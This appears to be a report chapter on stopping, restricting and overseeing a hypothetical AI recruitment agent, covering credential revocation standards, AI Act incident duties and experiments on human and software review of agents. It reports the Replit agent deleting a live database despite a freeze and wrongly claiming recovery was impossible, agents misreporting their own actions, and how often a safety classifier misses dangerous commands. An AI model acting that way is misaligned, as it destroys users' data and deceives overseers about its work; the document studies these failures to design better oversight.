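*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines how a receiving system can ask the issuer whether a token is active. The mail server sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies whether it is active and often adds its permissions and expiry time. If the token has been revoked, the authorisation server replies only that it is inactive, without giving a reason. The method also works with self-contained tokens, so a mail server can check the signature first and then ask about revocation.

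Each query to the authorisation server adds a delay. If the delay is 50 milliseconds, 2,000 queries add 100 seconds over a day, which nobody would notice in an agent that acts about every 14 seconds. At 5,000 operations a minute, the server would have to handle about 83 queries a second for one agent.

Receiving systems often reuse an answer for a while to reduce this load. Richer warns that a revoked token still works during that time, and advises designers to set its length according to how sensitive the system is and how likely a revocation is. Highly sensitive systems can turn reuse off. For the recruitment agent, it would be sensible to check the token for every outgoing e-mail and to reuse answers for a minute when the agent reads CVs.

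Checking every call also makes the mail server dependent on a second system. If each system works 99.9% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both work at once 99.8% of the time (0.999² ≈ 0.998). If all 2,000 actions depended on two such systems, about four would fail on an average day, compared with two if they depended on only one.

Someone has to decide in advance what the mail server does when the authorisation server doesn't respond. Accepting the token keeps the agent working, but it also lets revoked tokens through, so an attacker who can disrupt the authorisation server could keep using a stolen token. In recruitment, refusing is the better default, as it is for an unanswered warning. Richer recommends something similar for a related problem, saying that an authorisation server that can't determine a token's state should report it as inactive.

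If the employer rents its e-mail from a large provider, the provider chooses the token design and how often to check tokens. The employer can still ask how long a token keeps working after it is revoked, and it should have the answer before connecting an agent.

### Notices between systems

A receiving system that checks only once an hour could act on a change up to an hour late. Alternatively, the issuer can send a notice when something changes. On 16 September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which sets identity standards, approved three specifications for this. Until then, it says, systems that relied on another organisation's login had no way to receive security updates after the login, although sessions often last days or weeks.

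*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the notices are delivered. They can concern people, devices or "robotic principals", a term broad enough to include agents. The sender can push each notice to the receiver's web address, or the receiver can collect notices at intervals. If the mail server collected notices every five minutes, the recruitment agent could perform up to 20 actions before the server received the notice. Under the July 2026 draft profile, collection is the default when a receiver doesn't specify a method, so an employer that wants faster delivery has to make sure the receiver specifies push.

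*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what the notices contain, and several fit the states between normal operation and revocation. A "risk level change" notice could accompany a warning. A "token claims change" notice can show that a role has been restricted to read-only. A "session revoked" notice ends a session and can include the time, a reason, and whether an administrator, a user, a policy or a system initiated it.

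The standard fits the agent's own keys less well. The "credential change" notice's list of credential types includes passwords, PINs and certificates but not API keys or OAuth tokens. Two systems can add a type, but only by private agreement on top of the standard.

Sending a notice doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a notice to be only information or to require enforcement, depending on the deployment. The July 2026 draft requires a product to support only one of three uses, which are ended sessions, changed credentials, and devices that no longer meet security rules, so a product that handles only devices could comply. The employer should ask its mail provider whether it ends sessions when it receives a "session revoked" notice, and how quickly.

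### Open sessions, copied keys and sub-agents

Some systems check a credential only when a connection opens. An agent already connected to the applicant database might keep reading files after an administrator deletes its key. The stop procedure therefore has to close open connections too.

A copy of a revoked key is harmless, because the database rejects that key wherever it comes from. The danger is other keys the agent has found or created. For example, an agent that can run its own code might set up a new account. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

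Revoking credentials doesn't retrieve data either. The AEPD points out in its February 2026 guidance that an agent's memory and logs contain personal data, and that outside services may store more in their own logs or agent memories. If the recruitment agent has sent CVs to a text-recognition service, those CVs stay there after every credential is revoked.

Agents can also pass permissions to other agents. Suppose the recruitment agent hands scanned CVs to a sub-agent and lets it read the database under the recruitment agent's authority. Under AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), when the recruitment agent loses that permission, so do the sub-agent and any agent further down the chain. The sub-agent keeps any permissions it holds in its own right.

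That rule protects unrelated work, but it can leave a sub-agent running in an emergency. If the software company had given the sub-agent its own database key, the sub-agent could go on processing CVs under faulty instructions after its parent had stopped. The employer's list of credentials should therefore include every sub-agent's and note which ones to revoke together.

AEGIS also describes a kill switch that can stop one agent, one session, or every agent acting for a particular person. The last option would be useful if someone broke into the head of recruitment's account. Organisations that follow the draft would have to publish the longest time a revocation takes to reach all their systems, and provide a way to verify it. The draft postpones the question of how a revocation reaches another organisation. AEGIS is a private initiative and the document is version 0.1, so it is more useful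 as a checklist than as a description of current products.

### Two stops that came too late

An incident in August 2025 involved that gap between organisations. Hundreds of companies used Drift, an AI chat agent from the software firm Salesloft, to talk to potential customers, and had given it OAuth tokens for their customer databases at Salesforce. According to Kolhe, attackers stole the tokens and extracted data between 8 and 17 August, exposing more than 700 companies. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, did not hear of it until 23 August.

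The thieves used the agent's access, but the agent itself had not malfunctioned. Each company's system accepted the tokens because they were still valid. By the time Drift's credentials were revoked, the thieves had taken the data, which included 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens from its support records. The revocation didn't disable those API tokens, so Cloudflare had to replace them itself, but for three days it didn't know it needed to.

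The month after the breach, the OpenID Foundation approved its specifications for notifying connected organisations of a revocation. Kolhe's article, published half a year later, concludes that these organisations have no standard way to receive such notice. That was close to true during the breach, but the obstacle since then has been getting companies to use the specifications. Prompt notice on 20 August would have given Cloudflare three more days to replace its tokens, though only earlier detection could have prevented the theft.

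In the second case the agent itself caused the damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The agent had told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database, but he did so and recovered the data.

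Revoking the agent's credential could not have stopped the deletion in time, because a delete command can finish within seconds, long before a person has read an alert. A shorter token lifetime would not have helped either, since five minutes is as sufficient as an hour for running the command. Lemkin needed an agent whose credential did not permit it to delete live data.

### Separate and narrow credentials

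Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, and AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for individual users, warns against relying on instructions. According to the guide, written limits guide an agent but don't replace permissions and confirmations. The guide also distinguishes reading from sending, changing or deleting. It recommends giving an agent access to one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, reviewing the connections regularly, and avoiding "always allow" unless it is really necessary.

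In *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, an article from a training company, Hennis (2026) reports that the authority published the guide on 27 October 2026. Hennis suggests that an organisation use the advice to decide each agent's permissions once, instead of leaving the choice to whichever employee connects the agent.

The recruitment agent's three credentials already let the employer cut off e-mail while the agent goes on reading applications. They are too broad for the restricted state, though, in which the agent may send acknowledgements but no rejections or invitations. The mail server receives the same token for all three kinds of message and can't tell them apart. The employer could filter messages in the software between the agent and the mail server, or it could divide the access further:

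| Credential | What it permits | What stops if someone revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Application reader | Opening the files of current applicants | All work on new applications |
| Score writer | Adding scores, with old values kept | Scoring and ranking |
| Acknowledgement sender | One fixed message to new applicants | Acknowledgements |
| Decision sender | Messages that a recruiter has approved | Rejections and invitations |
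| Interview calendar | Bookings in one shared calendar | New interviews |

With this division, the restriction at 10:30 would have meant blocking the last two credentials. None of the five lets the agent delete an applicant's record or write freely in the head of recruitment's name.

The agent also needs its own identity. Its e-mail and calendar tokens currently come from the head of recruitment's account, so an administrator who cancelled all of that user's tokens would also disconnect the head of recruitment's phone. That risk could make someone hesitate in an emergency.

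GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes an August 2026 change to the software platform's emergency controls, which had previously applied to all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can now revoke one type, such as personal access tokens, and leave the user's SSH keys (another way of logging in) working. GitHub records each action in an audit log and emails the affected users.

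Sorting credentials by type is still fairly coarse. If three agents use personal access tokens from the same account, revoking that type stops all three. Giving each agent its own account solves this, but the employer then has more accounts and credentials to track. Each needs an owner and an expiry date, because a forgotten credential will be missed when someone has to revoke it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up these questions in a February 2026 concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In the paper, which is not itself a standard, NIST proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth, could apply to agents, and asks for comments.

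### Reaching a safe state

Revoking an agent's credentials blocks its next action but doesn't undo what it has already done. AEGIS acknowledges that an agent may be partway through a plan whose earlier steps are irreversible, but it gives no rules for dealing with the partly completed work. Someone has to work out these rules for each process before the agent starts.

To invite a candidate to an interview, the agent reserves a calendar slot, sends an e-mail and records the appointment in a database. The database can undo its own half-finished changes, but no single system can undo a change that spans the calendar, the mail server and the database. The usual solution is a compensating step, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as releasing the reserved slot.

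The order of the steps determines how much repair a stop requires. If the agent sends the e-mail first, a stop can leave a candidate with an appointment that doesn't exist. If it reserves the slot first, the possible outcomes are milder:

| Last step the agent finished | What the stop leaves behind | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving the slot | An empty booking | Release the slot |
| Sending the invitation | A real appointment missing from the database | Add the record |
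| Recording the appointment | Nothing unfinished | None |

The AEPD recommends designing certain agent actions to be reversible. For the recruitment agent, that could include marking records as withdrawn instead of deleting them.

An action still in progress when the agent is stopped is harder to classify. The agent may have asked the mail server to send an invitation and lost the connection before the reply arrived. Repeating the request could send the invitation twice, and dropping it could mean the candidate never gets one. The person or program that cleans up should check the mail server's list of sent messages. If the software gives every message its own number, the mail gateway can also discard repeats.

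Suspension cancels the proposals waiting for approval, but approved messages may already have left the queue. Suppose the software implements the two-hour delay for rejections by handing each message to the mail server, scheduled for later delivery. The mail server checks the token when it accepts the message, so revoking the token an hour later doesn't prevent delivery. An administrator would have to delete the message from the mail server's outgoing list. It is safer to keep delayed messages in the employer's own queue and present the token only when sending them.

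For an ordinary fault, the employer can stop the agent in this order:

1. The software blocks new actions.
2. It gives the current action up to 30 seconds to finish.
3. It suspends all the credentials and closes open connections.
4. A separate program lists unfinished work and carries out the compensating steps.
5. The managers decide which credentials to revoke.

The separate program needs its own credentials because the agent's credentials no longer work. It should be ordinary software with permission only to read the list of sent messages, release bookings and complete missing records, not to message candidates. A recruiter can telephone anyone who needs an apology.

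If someone has stolen a credential, revocation comes before cleanup. Thirty seconds is long enough to copy a large part of the applicant database, which would do much more harm than leaving an empty booking.

For some tasks, an abrupt stop is the main danger. An agent might move 10,000 applicant records to a new database, deleting each original after copying it. If the employer stops it after 6,000, neither database is complete, and recruiters may overlook thousands of people. If the agent instead copies every record and compares the two databases before deleting any originals, the employer can stop it at any point and still have one complete database. A financial firm that cancels its unexecuted orders may already have completed a purchase but not the sale meant to offset it, so it also needs a trader who can close the position by hand. If an agent's fallback is a simpler control system,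 that system has to take over before the agent loses its access.

The employer can find out whether these measures work only by testing them. According to Hennis, the Spanish guide's tenth recommendation is to know how to halt an agent and revoke its access before the need arises. The guide also expects providers to offer a way to stop the agent immediately.

A drill could use a copy of the recruitment agent with invented applicants. Someone orders the stop at 10:00:00, and the testers then look up the last action that each receiving system accepted. If the mail server accepted its last message at 10:04:30, the agent had four and a half minutes to keep acting, enough for 18 actions at its usual pace. The testers should also search for bookings without invitations and check that the receiving systems themselves refused the agent's requests. If the agent had only stopped sending requests, the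 mail server's log would also show no new messages, but the agent's token might still work.

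## How well human reviewers catch an agent's errors

A stop procedure helps only if someone notices the fault. In the invented incident, the recruiter missed it and approved an unfair rejection. Experiments suggest that such misses are common, even among people who believe they checked carefully.

Psychologists studied how well people catch machines' errors long before AI agents existed, often with pilots and plant operators. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and described two related effects. Complacency means poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the machine didn't report, or to follow its wrong advice. They found both effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation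 bias. If so, making overseers aware of the bias, as Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act envisages, will not achieve much on its own.

### A hiring experiment with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the recruitment agent comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already completed a test. Those seeking jobs had added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers paid the professionals according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved.

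One group of 460 professionals decided without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received them from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair model did not show this preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

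Yet even when the model rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Advice that changes only a few decisions can still produce discrimination if it always favors the same group.

The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer instructions on when to override an AI system. An employer that wants its recruiters to object should probably tell them so in writing.

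EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design unit, concludes from the experiment that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It had no group in which the model decided alone, and the professionals probably reduced the effect of the generic model's bias, since they ignored much of its advice. They also saw only six characteristics of each applicant, whereas a recruiter can read the CV.

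### Three experiments with agents

People who supervise an agent have to check its work, not just a recommendation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a "silent" defect in the other two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

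Human reviewers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In one task, the program was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should have been zero.

Most participants did try to check the code:

- In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than the compulsory check.
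- In 40, they tested something related to the task's requirements.
- In 35, their test produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.

In five tasks, the proof was on the screen and the participant misread it. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. A recruiter's assurance that a rejection looked fine is therefore weak evidence that it was.

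A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the last study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. With the standard display, participants judged 73% of the answers correctly. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 77% correctly, a difference of two answers out of 48.

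The new display did save time when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, cutting the average from 271 seconds to 230. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old display. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test an approval screen before relying on it.

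The largest experiment tested how people respond to individual permission requests. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment, which had 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

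The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, so people protecting their own database might do better. But the dangerous command was in plain view, whereas a recruiter has to compare a rejection with a CV and a job description to see that it is unfair.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. Its engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93%. An approval rate means little, however, unless we also know how many of the requests should have been refused.

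Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse how reviewers catch errors using signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from background noise. Here, the signal is an error in the output. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, approving a wrong output is a miss, and objecting to a correct output is a false alarm.

Signal detection theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones) from their threshold (how much evidence they need before objecting). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, points out that a single accuracy score cannot separate higher sensitivity from a lower threshold.

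The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer's objections are no better than chance.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 rejections of job applicants over about three weeks, and 40 of them are wrong. Three recruiters each review all 1,000. Eva reads every CV and objects when she is fairly sure a rejection is wrong. Jonas reads none of the CVs and objects to every twentieth rejection. Marta also reads every CV and judges them as well as Eva does, but she objects as soon as she has a real doubt.

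| Recruiter | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 30 | 10 | 20 | 95% | 2.7 |
| Jonas | 2 | 38 | 48 | 95% | 0 |
| Marta | 36 | 4 | 73 | 89% | 2.7 |

Eva and Jonas have the same approval rate, but Eva protects 30 candidates from unfair rejection and Jonas protects two. A perfect recruiter would approve 96%, more than either of them.

Marta has the same sensitivity as Eva but a lower threshold for objecting. She protects six more candidates but makes 53 more needless objections. Since a needless objection takes a few minutes and a miss can deprive someone of a job, the employer would probably prefer Marta's threshold. It can try to get reviewers to adopt that threshold by telling them to object when in doubt. Raising sensitivity is harder because it takes better evidence, more time or more skill.

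Claude Code's 97% approval rate could mean that users catch every dangerous command, if only 3% of commands are dangerous, or equally that they never read the commands. The experiment suggests that careful reading is unlikely. But Anthropic does not say how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their d′. Some testers may have noticed that the command looked odd and approved it because they weren't sure.

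Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject some plans as a matter of taste, so the rejection rate isn't evidence that they find more errors in plans.

Many users eventually stop approving each action individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed, and argues against rules that would require approval of every action.

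The figures are compatible with that reading, but they measure interventions, not the harmful actions users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow or excessive. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, while an employer seldom learns how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

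### Why an agent's work is harder to check

People often judge an agent's work by the agent's own account of it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked the agent for a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analyses users' reports of failed delegation and lists agents' misrepresentation of their own actions as one of the main types of failure.

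Long chains of actions are also hard to review, because a full list of steps is tiring to read and a summary can leave out the step that went wrong. Participants in the Microsoft studies who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. For the recruitment agent, a summary such as "read CV, compared experience, scored 0.41, proposed rejection" would seem reasonable even if the agent had misread a date on the CV.

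Checking may also take longer than an employer planned. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Part of the difference was repair time. Even so, the employer should test its guess that four minutes is enough for each rejection.

Some errors are visible only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks. Fairness between groups is mainly a matter for systemic oversight.

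Suppose the agent scores everyone with a career break 0.05 too low. If scores normally vary by about 0.15 (one standard deviation), nobody could detect this in one file. In a week, the agent scores 500 people, 125 of whom have a career break. Chance would typically create a gap of about 0.15 × √(1/125 + 1/375) ≈ 0.015 between the two groups' averages, so a gap of 0.05 would stand out. Someone would still have to find out whether the gap had a legitimate cause. By the end of the week, the agent would have proposed about 350 rejections, and the recruiter would have approved most of them in good faith.

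### Giving reviewers a better chance

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence for asking people for approval less often. The recruitment agent proposes 70 rejections a day, which is more than 50, but reading a CV differs from glancing at a command, so attention may decline at a different rate. The employer could ask the recruiter to approve the scoring criteria for each vacancy before the agent starts. The recruiter can question a criterion like "no gaps in employment" more easily then than while reading the day's seventieth CV.

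When the recruiter reviews a rejection, the order of information on the screen may matter. The recruiter could read the CV and record a first opinion before the software shows the agent's score. Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance on AI advice compared with showing explanations, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Hiding the score also lets the recruiter's own prejudices influence the decision more, and the professionals who decided alone in the Commission's experiment were biased too.

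Planted test cases are more promising, because they give reviewers feedback they otherwise rarely get. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. In the second round, they targeted their checks better and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. One participant said they took the feedback as a sign that "there might be a trap in the questions". The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

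The effect of a warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a hint at most. If the pattern is real, an annual training day would do little, and planted errors scattered through ordinary work would do more.

The recruitment software could add two invented applicants a week to the queue, each wrongly recommended for rejection, and tell the recruiter afterwards whether they caught the errors. It would have to mark these cases internally to keep them out of the statistics on real candidates. The recruiter should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones.

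Tests with planted errors take a long time to give a precise estimate. If a recruiter has caught 15 of 20 planted errors after ten weeks, the hit rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. At the same hit rate after 100 cases, which would take nearly a year, it would still run from about 65% to 83%. Pooling several recruiters' results gives a precise estimate sooner but hides differences between them. The tests also cover only faults that somebody has thought of. A recruiter could score well by objecting to everything, so the employer needs to count false alarms too, for example by having a colleague re-read a sample of the objections.

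A second reviewer helps most with errors that one person already has a fair chance of finding. In the coding experiment, participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time and another defect only 8%. Two independent reviewers with the same abilities would catch the refund defect about 94% of the time (1 − 0.25²), but the harder one only about 15% (1 − 0.92²). The reviewers would have to work separately, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Doing every review twice would add 4 hours and 40 minutes a day, so the employer might reserve second reviews for a sample or for borderline candidates.

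There is less evidence on rotation and caseload limits. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, mention a maximum duration for oversight work as something an auditor could check, but they propose no number. The decline over long sessions in Anthropic's experiment makes such a limit plausible. Rotation has a drawback, however, if the fresh reviewer knows less. Among participants in the coding study, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups had only six and seven members, but the pattern suggests that a recruiter who knows the vacancy is a better reviewer than a rested colleague who knows only the software.

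A caseload limit needs a rule for what happens when the recruiter reaches it. If the agent keeps proposing rejections, the queue grows and the recruiter will be tempted to hurry. The software could instead stop proposing rejections for the day, which would make candidates wait but leave enough time for each review.

### Letting software check first

Anthropic's experiment also tested a software reviewer, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the model would have allowed, so together they would have stopped 943.

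According to Anthropic, this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the contents of files the agent has read. Those explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and hostile instructions in a file don't reach it. When the engineers included that material, the reviewer performed worse. Recruitment is harder because nobody can judge a rejection without the CV, which may contain the hostile instruction. Checking the score against facts extracted from the CV, such as employment dates, would be a partial solution.

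An earlier version of the software missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says the software does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the software is better than constant confirmation requests, but stresses that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment would still have got through.

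The main objection to pre-screening is that it moves people's reliance from the agent to the screening software. If software caught 89% of the 40 errors in the 1,000 proposed rejections, about four would remain among roughly 960 cases. The recruiter, who used to see nearly three wrong rejections a day, would now see one every three or four days. Candidates would be much better off, but the recruiter would find it harder to stay alert for the remaining errors and easier to assume that whatever passed the software is fine.

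Reviewers may also use AI to do their reviewing without telling anyone. McClune's opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. An employer that counts on a human check and a software check may then have two software checks, which could miss the same errors.

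Pre-screening still seems worthwhile, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands without it. The employer should mix some unflagged cases and planted errors into the recruiter's queue to check what the software misses and whether the recruiter is still reading. It should also test the software on recruitment errors, because a high score on dangerous commands is little evidence that the software will catch unfair rankings.

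### Does human review legitimise bad systems?

The harshest critics think oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He said the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and let vendors and public bodies shift the blame to the reviewer. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use was justified and that evidence supported their form of oversight.

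Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that poor design can create an illusion of control, but they believe an organisation can achieve effective oversight if it gets the people, the technology and the working conditions right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight of automated decisions effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and finds that even training and displaying confidence scores do not help consistently.

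The experiments mostly support Green's view of the ordinary approval button. A reviewer who sees dozens of requests, gets no feedback and relies on the agent's summary will probably miss most serious errors. Support for well-designed review comes from smaller and more tentative results, such as the improvement after feedback and the better performance of skilled programmers. Even after feedback, participants in the coding study missed nearly half of the silent defects.

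Defenders of human review can also accept Green's demand for evidence in advance. Before the recruitment agent contacts its first real candidate, the employer could have its recruiters review a few hundred invented applications that contain known errors, and calculate the share of each type of error they catch. If they catch 80% of misread dates but 10% of unfairly low scores for career breaks, their approval is a reasonable safeguard against misread dates but almost none against the unfair scores. The employer would then need a statistical check on how the agent scores candidates with career breaks, or would need to have people score those candidates instead.

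## Reporting, repair and restoring access after a suspension

Some errors will get past even well-tested reviewers, as one unfair rejection did in the invented incident. After the deputy stopped the recruitment agent at 10:50, the employer had to decide whom to tell, how to correct the harm to candidates and when to restore the agent's access. The AI Act has rules for reporting and correcting faults, but no procedure for restoring an agent's access.

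### When a suspension becomes a legal matter

Suspending an agent doesn't in itself oblige an employer to notify anyone, since it may only mean that nobody answered a warning. But if the employer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may make it present a risk, Article 26(5) requires the employer, as deployer, to suspend its use and to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay". This is the national authority that checks AI systems in use and can demand documents, corrections or withdrawal. Under Article 79(1) and EU product law, a system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

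In the invented incident, the employer had such a reason by 10:48, when the deputy's test showed that the agent was penalising a career break. Restricting the agent would then not have been enough, because it would have continued to score people.

The Digital Omnibus kept the wording of Articles 20, 26, 73 and 86, but they now have different start dates. Articles 20 and 26 apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. Articles 73 and 86 are in a chapter that the legislators did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. Formally, providers of high-risk systems already have to report serious incidents, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone has to report yet. The example below assumes that all the duties apply.

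### From a resolved alert to a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

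A recruitment agent is most likely to infringe fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the fullest official interpretation of Article 73. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published this draft on 26 September 2025, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a final version.

The Act sets no minimum scale for reportable infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission would count only infringements that significantly interfere with these rights "on a large scale", so that authorities don't receive reports that need no action, but it gives no number for that scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. In another, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis after an AI system misreads a scan. This second example suggests that a candidate's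 rejection would still count as an indirect result of the agent's output even if a recruiter approved it.

An employer could work through these questions in order:

| Question | If no | If yes | The faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the alert point to a real fault? | Close the case and note why | Continue | Yes |
| Could the fault present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights? | Repair it and tell the provider where relevant | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authority | Yes, because it could discriminate against women |
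| Has it led to one of the four results above? | Keep the case open as a risk | Treat it as a serious incident and inform the provider immediately | Uncertain |
| Did it cause a death, disrupt critical infrastructure or amount to a widespread infringement? | The provider reports within 15 days | The provider reports within 10 days for a death and 2 days otherwise | Possibly widespread |

It is unclear how many people were affected. One woman received an unfair rejection, but the software company may have installed the same update for 60 employers. If each sent one such rejection, 60 people suffered the same discrimination, though no employer saw more than one case. Only the software company can put the cases together, so employers should tell it about faults even when their own case looks small.

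The update might also be a "widespread infringement", which can require that the same operator harmed people's collective interests in at least three EU countries at the same time. The European Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. These examples don't settle whether job applicants share such an interest.

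### Deadlines and authorities

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The 15-day limit starts when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. It isn't clear whether the limit starts for the provider when only the deployer knows, so it is safer to count from the date either of them first knew. A provider that is short of time may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

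The deployer has less time, because it must "immediately" inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Under the draft, a provider that hasn't answered within 24 hours counts as unreachable, and the deployer takes over its duties under Article 73. An employer therefore needs a contact at the software company who answers at weekends.

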